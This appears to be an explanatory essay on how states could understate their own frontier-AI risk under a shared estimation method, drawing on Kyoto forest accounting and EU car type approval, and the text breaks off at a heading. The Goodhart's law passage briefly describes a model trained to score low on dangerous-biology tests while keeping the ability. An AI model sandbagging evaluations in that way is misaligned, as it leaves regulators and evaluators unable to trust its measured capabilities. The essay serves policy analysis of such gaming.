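# How states could understate their own AI risk under a shared method, and what review would deter it

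## What a shared risk method is and how a state can understate its risk within it

A risk estimation method is a procedure for working out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers use such methods for dams, and insurers use them for storms. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, the harms are catastrophic ones, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a system escaping its operators' control. A shared method is a procedure that several states have agreed to apply, each to its own case. As of December 2026 there is none for AI catastrophe, though groups of governments have been asking for common standards since 2024. The states applying a shared method will care about the result, and anyone designing one has to take that into account.

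### The parts of a method

A flood estimate illustrates the parts of a risk method. The scope defines what the estimate must count, such as which rivers and towns. Inputs are measured or reported facts, such as gauge readings. Parameters are numbers or settings that someone has to choose because nobody can observe them directly, such as how much heavier the rain will get by 2050. The baseline is the value against which the assessor judges the result, such as the damage in an average decade. The last part is the reported result, which is all that most outsiders see of the calculation.

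The national assessor is the public body that applies the method inside a state. For AI, the scope would be a list of models and the settings in which people use them. Test scores and incident reports would be inputs. One parameter would be the safeguard credit, the share by which the assessor lowers the risk estimate on the assumption that protective measures work. Another would be how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget or further training to get a model to show its full ability.

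Governments want a shared risk method because the risks of AI cross borders. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, states, "Frontier models transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact." If each state estimates risk in its own way, one state's "low risk" cannot be compared with another's, and states cannot apply a common limit. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but did not guarantee it. They expect AI to be harder than climate change because its effects are more difficult to measure and affect national strategic interests more directly.

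### Why a low result is attractive

Suppose a state gains G from developing a frontier system, the system has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in which the world loses L, and the state would bear a share s of that loss. A government that considers only its own interest goes ahead whenever G is larger than s × p × L, even though the world's expected loss is p × L. For example, if G is 10, p × L is 40 and s is one tenth, the state expects to gain 10 and lose 4, so it goes ahead. Everyone else expects to lose 36 in return for whatever benefits spill over to them.

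This calculation is simplified. Benefits do cross borders, and a bad enough catastrophe would wipe out the developing state's gains too, so a government that believed p was high might stop for selfish reasons alone. The calculation also explains only why a state might take too much risk, and its reason for understating that risk depends on what other states do with its report.

Suppose a result above an agreed threshold triggers duties or limits that cost the state C. A state that understates its risk avoids this cost unless reviewers catch it, which happens with probability q, and then it owes C plus a penalty F. Understating is therefore cheaper on average than honest reporting when q × (C + F) is less than C. If reviewers catch one false report in five, the penalty must be more than four times C to make honesty cheaper, and states seldom agree to face penalties that large. A government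 that understates its risk can still take the danger seriously in private, keeping one estimate for its own use and publishing a lower one.

The incentive to understate risk depends on the result having consequences for the state. Where it has none, a government may be happy to publicise danger. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, to publish a letter on the growing risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A state with no frontier developers, or a government trying to pass a domestic AI law, might even prefer a high risk estimate.

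In a state that has AI developers, the government both assesses the industry and promotes it. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) accepts a role for governments in managing the risks of frontier models, and also endorses governance that fosters an AI industry "with the goal of maximizing the potential benefits of AI for our economies". Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI is likewise meant both to unlock the technology's opportunities and to manage it safely. This dual role is not improper, and most governments handle most industries this way. But an official who signs off a high risk estimate makes work harder for colleagues responsible for growth.

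### Four points of entry

A state that wants a lower result can look for it in the scope, the inputs, the parameters or the report.

Take scope. The Seoul ministers wrote of frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, and under a method with that wording a state could leave out a powerful model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory. The omission would be a large one, because risks now emerge earlier, during AI development itself, as the British institute wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). (It is not clear how much the ministers meant by the phrase. They dropped it in the same paragraph when they turned to thresholds for severe risk.)

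An assessor might understate risk through the choice of inputs, for example by entering the test scores that a developer obtained on an early version of a model and never asking for the later, higher ones. Companies hold much of the relevant data, and Pouget and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could influence what they share. A state can therefore end up with inputs that understate its risk without having asked for them.

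Parameters probably give a state the most room to understate its risk, because assessors must choose them and the evidence rarely settles on one value. If tests suggest that a model's safeguards stop somewhere between 60 and 95 per cent of attempts at misuse, an assessor who uses 95 will estimate one eighth of the risk that a colleague who uses 60 will. Assessors must also choose a baseline. An assessor who counts only the danger that a new model adds to what existing models already make possible will find almost every release harmless, no matter how much the total risk has grown over successive models.

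A state could also understate its risk in the report it publishes. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, so a state could declare its worst finding sensitive and publish the rest. The exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would itself be dangerous, but a state could easily use that same reason to hide a damaging result.

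### From honest disagreement to falsification

These moves vary widely in how bad they are, and the safeguard credit can illustrate the whole range. At the mild end is honest disagreement, which no method will eliminate. Two careful assessors might study the same tests, in which hired attackers try to get past a model's safeguards, and one might conclude that the safeguards stop 70 per cent of attempts while the other concludes that they stop 90 per cent.

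A little further along, an assessor who could defend any figure from 70 to 90 always picks 90 because the ministry would like it. Further still, the assessor gives the attackers only three days, knowing that they would need a month, because the rules set no minimum. This is permitted exploitation, which means lowering one's result through choices that the written rules allow but their purpose does not support. At the far end is falsification, which means supplying inputs that the state knows to be untrue or withholding inputs that the rules require. For example, the attackers break through, and the assessor leaves out that result even though the rules require it to be filed.

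Whether an act counts as exploitation or falsification therefore depends on how the rules are written as well as on what the state does. Under vague rules, a state rarely needs to lie. If a rule fixed the attackers' time at a month, some exploitation would become falsification, which is easier to condemn, and some would shift to whichever setting the drafters had left open.

Intent is hard to prove except at the far end of this range. A state may run a short test to understate its risk or simply to save resources. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that evaluators "do not have unlimited finances, people and time", and what they should prioritise is still an open question. Intent is also hard to prove because many people contribute to a state's estimate. A minister may hint at the answer they want, an official may pick the parameter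 and a company may supply the scores. Each may have acted defensibly, without anyone deciding to understate the risk.

Someone can eventually measure the pollution from a car exhaust or in a river, but events will not expose a false estimate of catastrophic risk until it is too late. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and the state reports 0.1 per cent, the probability of ten years without one is about 90 per cent under the true figure and about 99 per cent under the reported one. A decade without catastrophe is therefore very little evidence about which figure is right.

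An outsider can check whether an assessor's judgement calls mostly lower the estimated risk. Honest errors should fall on both sides. If an assessor made eight independent calls, each equally likely to raise or lower the result, all eight would lower it by chance only once in 256 times. But the calls are rarely independent, and a team of sincere optimists would produce the same pattern. A lopsided pattern is therefore a good reason to ask for the assessor's working, though it is weak evidence that the understatement was deliberate.

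### Goodhart's law

People usually explain such problems with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a central bank tries to use them to guide policy. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops measuring well when people turn it into a target. For example, a model's score on a test of dangerous biology may track its real ability while little depends on the score. Once a high score brings duties, a developer has a reason to train the model to do badly on such questions, which lowers the score but leaves the ability unchanged.

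The law does not predict when a measure will fail, and many measures still work after they become targets. Drivers have known about breath tests for decades, and the tests still measure drinking, because for most people the easiest way to pass is to drink less. Whether a measure holds up depends on whether it is easier to change the number than the thing it measures, and for an AI risk estimate with many free parameters it probably is. The law also does not cover outright falsification. An assessor may file a false score from a test that is still sound, and a better test would not prevent that. Because a measure can also become less reliable when everyone is honestly trying to meet it, its decline is weak evidence that anyone cheated.

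### Where matters stand in December 2026

The closest thing to a shared method is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The network's members are government bodies from the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain but not China. They want risk assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Some of these qualities would make manipulation harder, especially reproducibility, because it lets outsiders "replicate, verify and validate" an assessment. But the list gives no steps that a national assessor could follow to produce a numerical estimate. The members hope to build a "shared scientific basis" on these qualities, while each retains "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments". They also ask that estimates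 be balanced and consider how AI might help with major global problems, which could let an assessor offset risks with benefits within the estimate.

The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and some basic questions remain open. After its members met in San Diego in 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute listed among the unsettled questions whether evaluations should use "risk models" at all. A risk model is a theory of how the trait being tested could lead to harm, and without one, evaluators cannot turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe. Members did agree on more modest points, such as giving uncertainty estimates and describing what elicitation the testers did, and a best-practice document followed in July 2026. In October, AI Security Institute staff set out the institute's own work on technical practice,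 which could later inform formal standards, but the institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

States have made even less progress on common thresholds. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the EU planned to identify the levels at which risk from frontier models would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit of February 2025. The United States signed. China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The ministers also included existing safeguards in the criteria for assessing a model, so the text leaves unclear whether a state should report its risk before or after accounting for safeguards. In November 2026, twenty-one months after the French summit, the Paris declaration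 still contained no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

Three initiatives from the autumn of 2026 go further on checks. In September a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate common standards. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Twenty countries and the European Commission had signed by 21 September. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The appeal remains open to new signatures.

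The Paris declaration followed on 9 November. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risk, with common technical standards, and to publishing results in a standard format so that people can compare them. The early text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six states and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch version from the next day lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. In the Canadian text, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text adds verification to that list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

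Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal, which Burnham wants to see agreed during the country's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. But in September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The Chatham House commentary *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the support of the United States and China for the plan to succeed.

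Nearly all the checks in these texts apply to companies. The Paris signatories promise to comply with standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with evaluation by independent third parties. Nobody in that arrangement is assigned to check the authority's own estimate. The most likely place for such a review (a check by people or instruments outside the state's control) is the institution proposed in the September appeal, although the appeal does not specify what the institution would verify. Proposals for how verification might work exist, but no group of states has adopted one for national risk estimates.

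There is no agreed method yet, so there is no documented case of a state manipulating one. The possibility that states may do so is inferred from forestry, cars, budgets and whaling, where governments have long applied common rules to themselves and outsiders could later check the figures.

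## Forest accounting under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries, first for 2008–2012 and then for 2013–2020. Each state calculated its own emissions under common rules. Growing trees absorb carbon dioxide, and the negotiators let states use some of that uptake to offset emissions from power stations, cars and factories. A state whose accounts overstated its forests' contribution could burn more coal and still stay within its limit.

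States improved their forest results mainly by bargaining over the rules before they took effect, and then by choosing among the options the rules left open. Very little of what they did looks like falsification, but some of their choices among these options improved results by tens of millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

### Why forests are hard to count

A forest is a sink when it takes up more carbon than it gives off. The size of the sink depends heavily on the age of the trees, because old stands grow more slowly than young ones and are ready for felling. Krug explains in *Accounting of GHG emissions and removals from forest management* (2018) that many German and Austrian stands were replanted in the early and middle twentieth century and had matured by about 2000. Their uptake has shrunk since 1990 as the trees aged and foresters cut them, a decline that had little to do with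 the governments in office in 2008.

Weather and pollution also complicate the accounting. A storm can destroy a year's growth overnight, while extra carbon dioxide in the air and nitrogen pollution make trees grow faster without anyone's effort. In 2001 governments asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, for a practical way to separate the direct effects of human management from other effects. An IPCC meeting concluded in 2003 that scientists could not provide one. States settled for a rough substitute, under which everything that happens on land they class as managed counts as human-caused.

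The treaty system also separates reporting from accounting. *Science-based approach for credible accounting of mitigation in managed forests* (Grassi, Pilli and colleagues, 2018) describes this distinction as unique to land use. Reporting means estimating what the forests emitted and absorbed. Accounting means turning those estimates into credits, which make a state's target easier to meet, or debits, which make it harder. A state could report its forests honestly and still receive large credits.

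### Gross-net and net-net accounting

Under gross-net accounting, a state counts its net removals during the commitment period (the years to which its target applies) without comparing them with an earlier year. Under net-net accounting, it subtracts the net removals of a base year, usually 1990. If its forests removed R₀ tonnes in 1990 and remove R tonnes a year now, its annual credit is R tonnes under gross-net accounting and R − R₀ tonnes under net-net accounting. A state whose forests still remove carbon, but less than in 1990, therefore receives a credit under gross-net rules and a debit under net-net rules.

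Germany had such a sink. By Krug's figures, it had shrunk by about 17.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1990, to about 58.2 million tonnes in the first commitment period. Net-net accounting would have given Germany a debit of 17.4 million tonnes. The rule that applied, gross-net accounting, gave it a credit of 58.2 million, although a cap limited the usable part to about 4.5 million. Even after the cap, the two rules differed by about 22 million tonnes for the same forest.

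(Krug prints these figures as thousands of millions of tonnes, which cannot be right. A German sink of 58,179 million tonnes would be more than a hundred times the yearly uptake of all the EU's forests, which Grassi and colleagues put at about 430 million. The unit must be thousands of tonnes. Krug also leaves it unclear whether the figures are yearly, but they probably are. Krug, Koehl and colleagues (2009), in *Options for accounting carbon sequestration in German forests*, put the uptake at about 20 million tonnes of carbon in 2002, equal to some 73 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is the right order of size.)

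A state could have a fair reason to prefer gross-net accounting to net-net. Heavy storms hit Germany in early 1990 and flooded the market with timber. To support prices, the federal government restricted the felling of fir, spruce, oak and beech to between 40 and 80 per cent of the usual cut for two years. The forests therefore took up an unusually large amount of carbon in 1990, the treaty's base year. Krug and colleagues argue that net-net accounting against 1990 would have penalised Germany in every later period for missing an unrealistic level, whatever it did.

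Gross-net accounting has the opposite fault, because it rewards a state for trees that would have grown anyway. Negotiators called these rewards windfall credits. The treaty was supposed to reward changes in how people manage forests, but neither rule isolates those changes, and a state could make a respectable argument for whichever rule suited it.

### The bargains of the first period

At Kyoto, the United States, Canada, Japan, Russia and Australia wanted to count land use, land-use change and forestry (LULUCF) broadly and with few restrictions. Other governments feared windfalls and doubted the measurements. Macintosh (2011) describes the compromise in *LULUCF in the post-2012 regime*. Every state with a target had to count new forests and deforestation since 1990. Four other activities were optional: forest management, cropland management, grazing land management and revegetation. Japan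 inserted the option at the last minute. A state could use its own forecasts to pick the activities that would bring credits and leave out the rest, which Macintosh calls a "buffet approach".

A second late insertion came from Australia, which threatened not to sign unless it could add emissions from deforestation to its 1990 baseline. The resulting clause, the second sentence of Article 3.7, applies to states for which land-use change and forestry were a net source of emissions in 1990. There is a fair case for the clause, which the IPCC's *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry* presents as a way to correct anomalies. The ordinary rules counted emissions from deforestation in the commitment period but not in the base year, so a country that cleared land at the same rate in 1990 and 2010 would have appeared to raise its emissions.

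The clause was so valuable because the base year was 1990, when Australia cleared more land than in any other year in its history, according to *Meeting National Emissions Reduction Obligations* (2019), a case study of the country's climate diplomacy. Land-use emissions fell from about 133 million tonnes in 1990 to 14 million in 2012. More than half of that fall, 66 million tonnes, had already happened by 1997, when Australia was still negotiating. This was enough to offset growth of about 42 million tonnes in emissions from electricity, other stationary energy, transport and leaks from fuel production.

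Macintosh estimates that the clause was worth about 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year in the first period, and writes that the other governments did not know how large it was when they agreed to it. Australia's official target let its emissions rise to 108 per cent of their 1990 level. Macintosh calculates that, because of the clause, this was equivalent to a target of 142 per cent under the accounting that most other states used. He attributes the fall in clearing to climatic and market conditions, while the case study attributes much of it to state laws such as Queensland's. Laws may well explain the later years, but the baseline still let Australia claim a large reduction that happened before it made its promise.

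Australia had also argued for a lenient target because cutting emissions would cost it more than others, citing studies by a government economics bureau. The studies from before the Kyoto conference left out land use, and the bureau's 1999 study still did not model Article 3.7. Official projections from 2002 included some credits from new forests and reduced deforestation, but they probably missed about 50 million tonnes a year, or almost 90 per cent of the eventual amount. Australia's target looked harder to meet than it was, partly because the modellers had ignored the cheapest way to meet it.

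Each state could also choose its own definition of a forest, within set ranges for tree cover, height and area. The definition of "forest management", which governments settled in 2001, was even looser. Macintosh writes that states could interpret the phrase to include areas that absorbed carbon and exclude areas that released it. A state that did the same in a risk estimate would be manipulating its scope.

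Some smaller rules also favoured the state. A state did not have to account for land it had cleared between 1990 and 2007, but it could earn credits if trees grew back on that land afterwards. Newly planted forest could earn credits but never produce a net debit, even if the owner felled it during the commitment period. Negotiators made that exception because they did not want to penalise people for planting trees that happened to be ready for harvest in 2010. The exception was reasonable, but several such exceptions that all favour the state together bias its account.

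The main safeguard against windfalls was a cap on credits from managing existing forests. The cap was supposed to equal 15 per cent of a state's projected removals or 3 per cent of its base-year emissions, whichever was less. Krug sees no logic in tying a forest credit to a country's total emissions, since the limit depends partly on how much coal the country burned in 1990. The cap did keep Germany's credits small.

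Talks in The Hague collapsed in late 2000, and the United States announced its withdrawal from the Protocol in March 2001. When the remaining governments met in Bonn that July, they feared losing the treaty and negotiated exceptions to the cap for Russia, Japan and Canada. Krug writes that the concessions went to states whose ratification the others considered indispensable, and names Russia and Japan. Macintosh describes the compromise as explicitly designed to weaken several states' obligations through windfall credits. Because the states were following the rules, they had nothing to hide and reviewers could not have objected afterwards.

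### Reference levels and forecast logging

For 2013–2020, governments made it compulsory to count existing forests and changed the baseline. Each state would compare its forests' net emissions with a reference level, which in most cases was a forecast of those emissions if management carried on as usual. Using a forecast was a good idea because it can allow for ageing trees, so a state would not incur a debit merely because its forests were old or earn a credit merely because they were young and growing. Grassi and colleagues report that people generally saw reference levels as a step forward, despite concerns about them.

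Forecasting a forest's emissions requires a forecast of logging, which the state itself supplied. Suppose a country's forests take up 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the present rate of felling. If the government expects logging to hold steady and reports this honestly, the reference level is 50 million tonnes of uptake. If it forecasts a logging boom instead, the level might fall to 40 million. The table shows the yearly result in each case.

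| Forecast | What loggers do | Reference level (uptake, Mt) | Actual uptake (Mt) | Result (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady logging | Carry on as before | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Steady logging | Fell more | 50 | 40 | Debit of 10 |
| Logging boom | Carry on as before | 40 | 50 | Credit of 10 |
| Logging boom | Fell more | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the boom never arrives, the inflated forecast earns the country credits for 10 million tonnes a year, or 80 million over the eight years, without any change in its forestry. If the boom does arrive, the country avoids a debit even though an extra 10 million tonnes enter the atmosphere each year. Either way, the higher forecast improves its account by 10 million tonnes a year. European carmakers later gained from inflated starting values in much the same way. A second cap limited forest-management credits to 3.5 per cent of base-year emissions. If this country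 had emitted 200 million tonnes in its base year, it could use credits for only 7 million of the 10 million tonnes each year.

The forecast also affected how wood fuel was counted. Burning wood emits carbon dioxide, but national inventories leave these emissions out of the energy figures because the land-use figures are supposed to show the loss of the trees. If a government had already included the extra felling in its reference level, the loss produced no debit there either. Grassi and colleagues calculate that if rules of this kind continued, the EU could in principle lose a sink of up to 380 million tonnes a year without any of the loss appearing in the accounts. The 380 million figure is the extreme case, in which policy eliminated the entire uptake of the EU's long-established forests.

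Many states did forecast more logging, according to the UN climate convention secretariat's *Synthesis report of the technical assessments of the forest management reference level* (2011). Fourteen EU states used a common model that projected an 8 per cent rise in demand for timber. Switzerland assumed a rise of 35 per cent in harvested trees. Austria's forests were then taking up about 7.3 million tonnes a year, but it expected so much felling that it set its reference level at 2.1 million. Canada was more restrained and assumed the average harvest of 1990–2009.

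A few states did not use a forecast of this kind. Norway, Russia and Belarus chose their 1990 figure as the baseline, which amounted to net-net accounting and favours a state whose sink has grown since then. Japan chose zero, which amounted to gross-net accounting and gives a state credit for its whole sink. Greece used its 1990–2009 average because it lacked data on the age of its trees, and Cyprus and Malta extended their past trends. Tuvalu, a low-lying island state, objected in a submission that Macintosh quotes that "Parties are about to select their own methodology and set of assumptions".

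Countries could also still choose which forests to count. Australia defined managed forest so narrowly that it counted only about a tenth of the forest area in its national inventory, and it expected the counted area to grow as loggers moved into new private forests. Japan likewise counted only forest where particular practices, such as thinning, had been carried out.

Grassi and colleagues compared the EU states' reference levels with the harvests and forest inventories of 2013–2016, and found that loggers took about 45 million cubic metres a year less than the states had forecast. The forests also absorbed much more carbon dioxide than the reference levels assumed. The difference would have earned the EU credits of 110 to 120 million tonnes a year, but the cap reduced this to 70 or 80 million, about 1.3 per cent of the EU's 1990 emissions. For the EU as a whole, a cap of 3.5 per cent would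 have been around 200 million tonnes, more than the credits it would have earned without a cap, so the cap must have affected particular states with large forest credits and left others untouched.

To find the source of the credits, Grassi and colleagues modelled what would have happened if foresters had continued the practices of 2000–2009. They conclude that most of the credits reflected planned increases in logging that did not happen, and that little of the gain came from changes in management. The figures are preliminary, since they cover only half of the period. They are more persuasive because two of the five authors, Grassi and Pilli, worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which had helped develop the common forecasts for the fourteen states.

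The comparison does not prove that anyone inflated a forecast on purpose. Grassi and colleagues suggest that forecasters underestimated the effects of the 2009 economic crisis and that governments did not carry out some policies to increase felling. Forecasters in this field can also be badly wrong in good faith. In 2009 Krug and colleagues thought German forests would probably become a net source of carbon from 2008 onwards, but Krug later reported a large sink for those years. A ministry that wanted a low reference level in 2011 could therefore have found experts who sincerely supported one.

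### The technical assessment of 2011

Outside experts examined the reference levels before governments adopted them. In May and June 2011, six teams met in Bonn for two weeks to assess 38 submissions. Each team had six forestry specialists, half from developed countries with targets and half from other countries. They had to check that each state's information was transparent, complete, consistent, comparable and accurate, and make technical recommendations. They accepted the methodological assumptions in the national inventories as accurate and focused on how states had used them to build the reference levels.

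Within those limits, the reviewers found forest areas that did not match the national inventory, omitted carbon stores such as dead wood, and errors in harvest data. Most of the fourteen states that used the common model reran it. Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Poland corrected their own calculations. Croatia replaced its forecast for 2020 alone with an average for the whole period. Italy's level became stricter by almost 7 million tonnes a year after modellers used new harvest data.

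The assessment made the reference levels more consistent, but not stricter overall. The EU's combined level, including wood products, fell from 313.8 million tonnes of uptake a year to 306.9 million, which made credits slightly easier to earn. Corrections that loosened some countries' levels had outweighed those that tightened others. This is what one would expect if reviewers are looking for errors, because an error may have worked against the state that made it.

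The reviewers' stronger objections led only to recommendations. They wrote that France's reference level was "not consistent in itself" and that its scenario was not business as usual. They recommended that France explain the differences and use consistent harvest rates. Germany's level, excluding wood products, was an uptake of about 2 million tonnes a year, which implied that its sink would almost vanish. The reviewers found that Germany's predicted harvests were not documented well enough for a thorough assessment, and asked for more information in any revised submission. This is hard to reconcile with their general finding that every state's level was sufficiently transparent.

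The UNFCCC experts who reviewed New Zealand's reference level found a problem but could not require a change. New Zealand's model assumed that loggers had cut 30 per cent less area in 2009, and 24 per cent less in 2010, than they actually had. The trees it wrongly left standing were then available for felling in the years that the reference level covered, which the experts saw could overstate future emissions. They encouraged New Zealand to run the model again with a limit on the felling of overmature trees and to change its level "if necessary". Reviewers were also short of time. Romania submitted a revised estimate in August, too late for its reviewers to examine.

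Campaigners at the Durban climate conference that December thought the review was sound but objected to the policy. ECO's *LULUCF Reference Levels* (2011), an article in a newsletter for the talks, acknowledged that the experts had improved the transparency and technical quality of the levels. But the review "was never intended to assess the broader policy implications", and a state could still raise its emissions above current levels without penalty. The newsletter asked governments to reject the whole approach, but they adopted it.

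ECO was campaigning against reference levels, but Grassi and colleagues reached a similar view of the review seven years later and explained the difficulty more precisely. A forecast of logging depends on what a government's policies will achieve, so a reviewer who says that a planned power station will burn less wood than the ministry claims is judging national policy. States might not accept that from a technical panel. The rules excluded policies adopted after December 2009, but a 2008 plan for new wood-burning plants could still justify a forecast of heavy felling in 2018.

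### The EU's reference levels for 2021–2025

The EU kept reference levels after 2020 but excluded forecast policy changes from them. Under a 2018 regulation, each member state had to project how much carbon its forests would absorb if foresters continued the practices of 2000–2009 while the trees aged. If a state's foresters felled spruce at 80 years in that period, the projection had to assume they would continue to do so. Projected harvests could rise if more spruce reached that age, but not because the government planned to increase logging.

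The Commission first proposed 1990–2009 as the reference period, and in 2017 the European Parliament voted for 2000–2012. Krug points out that the Parliament's version could have included felling driven by recent bioenergy policies in the baseline. The legislators settled on 2000–2009, which ended before national policies under the 2009 renewable energy directive could have much effect on the forests.

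Even this stricter rule allowed many modelling choices. *Impact of modelling choices on setting the reference levels* (Forsell, Korosuo and colleagues, 2019) compares twelve versions of the calculation for the EU, each consistent with the regulation and the Commission's guidance. The versions varied the year in which the forecast started, how finely the model divided up the forest, where it placed clear-cutting, when felling took place and whether a changing climate affected growth. The EU's projected annual sink for 2021–2025 ranged from 319 to 397 million tonnes. The treatment of climate change and the placing of clear-cutting affected the result most, while the starting year made little difference.

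The range of 78 million tonnes a year comes to 390 million over the five years. For comparison, the regulation let member states use at most 280 million tonnes of surplus land-use removals over the whole decade against emissions from sectors such as transport and farming. Forsell and colleagues said they could not judge which version was preferable under the regulation, so they did not choose one. A government could submit any of the versions in good faith. A government that tried several and submitted the one with the smallest sink would be engaged in permitted exploitation, but its paperwork might look the same as that of a government acting in good faith.

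The Commission had more power over the result than the Bonn reviewers. States submitted drafts by the end of 2018, an expert group examined them, and the Commission issued recommendations in 2019. The states then revised their plans, and the Commission assessed them again before fixing every level in a legal act in October 2020. Korosuo, Vizzarri and colleagues report in *Forest reference levels under Regulation (EU) 2018/841 for the period 2021–2025* (2021) that the Commission accepted seventeen countries' revised levels unchanged (Britain still took part). It accepted six more, including those of France and Finland, after clarifications or corrections. For Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Germany, Cyprus and Poland, the Commission found assumptions or inconsistencies that did not fit the regulation, and it recalculated the levels itself. It explained the recalculations in its *Assessment of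 the revised national forestry accounting plans 2021-2025* (2020).

The adopted levels total a sink of 337 million tonnes a year, 18 per cent below the average reported for 2000–2009. The corrected Kyoto levels for 2013–2020 had assumed a fall of about 30 per cent from the same average. Korosuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the new criteria were more stringent and credible. They worked for the Joint Research Centre, which carried out the technical assessment, so they were partly judging their own work, but the smaller fall does support their view. The adopted levels may still be somewhat lenient. They assume 16 per cent more felling than in 2000–2009, whereas Grassi and colleagues, also projecting a continuation of past practice, had expected 9 per cent more for 2021–2030. The difference may simply be because national experts had better data on their own forests.

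The European Commission's *Annex to Commission Delegated Regulation amending Annex IV to Regulation (EU) 2018/841* (2020) gives the levels to the tonne. Bulgaria's is 5,105,986 tonnes of uptake a year. The range that Forsell and colleagues found shows that the levels are not known this precisely, but an exact figure is useful for settling accounts.

A fixed reference level also causes problems when methods change. States regularly improve their inventories and recalculate past years, and between 2011 and 2019 such recalculations reduced the estimate of the EU's sink by about 30 million tonnes a year. If a state recalculates its actual uptake but not its reference level, it can gain or lose credits from the change of method alone. Both Kyoto and the EU regulation address this with a technical correction, which applies the new method to the reference level too. Most of the remaining faults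 that the Commission's experts found in 2020 were mismatches between a state's reference level and its inventory, and Korosuo and colleagues expected technical corrections to deal with them at the end of the period.

### The states' defence

The states had a serious case for flexible rules, and their best argument concerned the age of forests. Two countries can manage their trees in the same way and get opposite results because one replanted in 1950 and the other in 1980. Krug, borrowing a phrase from earlier work, calls the use of a single year a "base year lottery", and the German storms of 1990 are an example. A multi-year average would have removed much of the luck but not the effect of ageing, which requires some kind of projection. Even Grassi and colleagues, who sharply criticised the Kyoto levels, wanted to keep projections and remove only the policy assumptions.

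Some governments and forest owners went further and argued that if careful management had produced a growing forest, its owners should be free to harvest all of the growth without a debit, as long as the stock of wood did not shrink. This is a reasonable principle of forestry, but it fails as carbon accounting. A shrinking sink leaves more carbon dioxide in the air, just as higher factory emissions do, and no other sector could leave out the effects of its own policies.

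The case for excluding natural disturbances is stronger in some countries than in others. Germany recovered the carbon lost to the great storm of December 1999 within about a year, and Krug and colleagues thought a single storm of that kind posed no severe risk to its compliance. In Canada, with its wildfires and insect outbreaks, or Portugal, where the burnt area varies greatly from year to year, a bad season could outweigh the results of good management. The second-period rules let states exclude emissions from major disturbances. Under the negotiators' draft, a state that used the exclusion would also have to forgo credit for regrowth on the same land. This is fair because it removes both the loss and the recovery from the accounts.

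The last argument is that the concessions kept states in the treaty. Macintosh, though highly critical of the rules, describes the Protocol as close to collapse in 2001. Stuart Eizenstat, a senior American official at the time of Kyoto, wrote in 1998 that the agreement was easy to criticise "until you consider the other options". If Russia and Japan had followed the United States out, there would have been no binding limits for forest credits to weaken. On this view, a government that cared about the climate could rationally accept a windfall for other states to keep them in the treaty.

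It is harder to judge whether the concessions were worth making, since nobody can know what the states would have done without them. Russia, Japan and Canada all ratified, but none of them took on a target for the second period. Australia got its clause in 1997 but refused to ratify until a new government did so in December 2007. The other states had granted that clause, in Article 3.7, in an emergency, but it stayed in force after 2012. In December 2015 Australia also won the right to carry a surplus of 128 million tonnes from the first period into the second.

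## Car emissions tests and national approval authorities in Europe

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, an authority in one member state has to certify that it meets EU rules on safety and pollution. This type approval is valid in every other member state. The limits and tests are the same everywhere in the EU, so the states share a method, as they did in forest accounting. But here companies supply most of the figures and the state vouches for them. A state can therefore accept understated emissions figures without producing a false one itself.

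For about ten years, Europe's national authorities went on certifying the test results of diesel cars despite evidence that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the test. This failing was separate from Volkswagen's fraud, which is what people mainly remember about the diesel scandal of 2015.

### How one state approves a car for all

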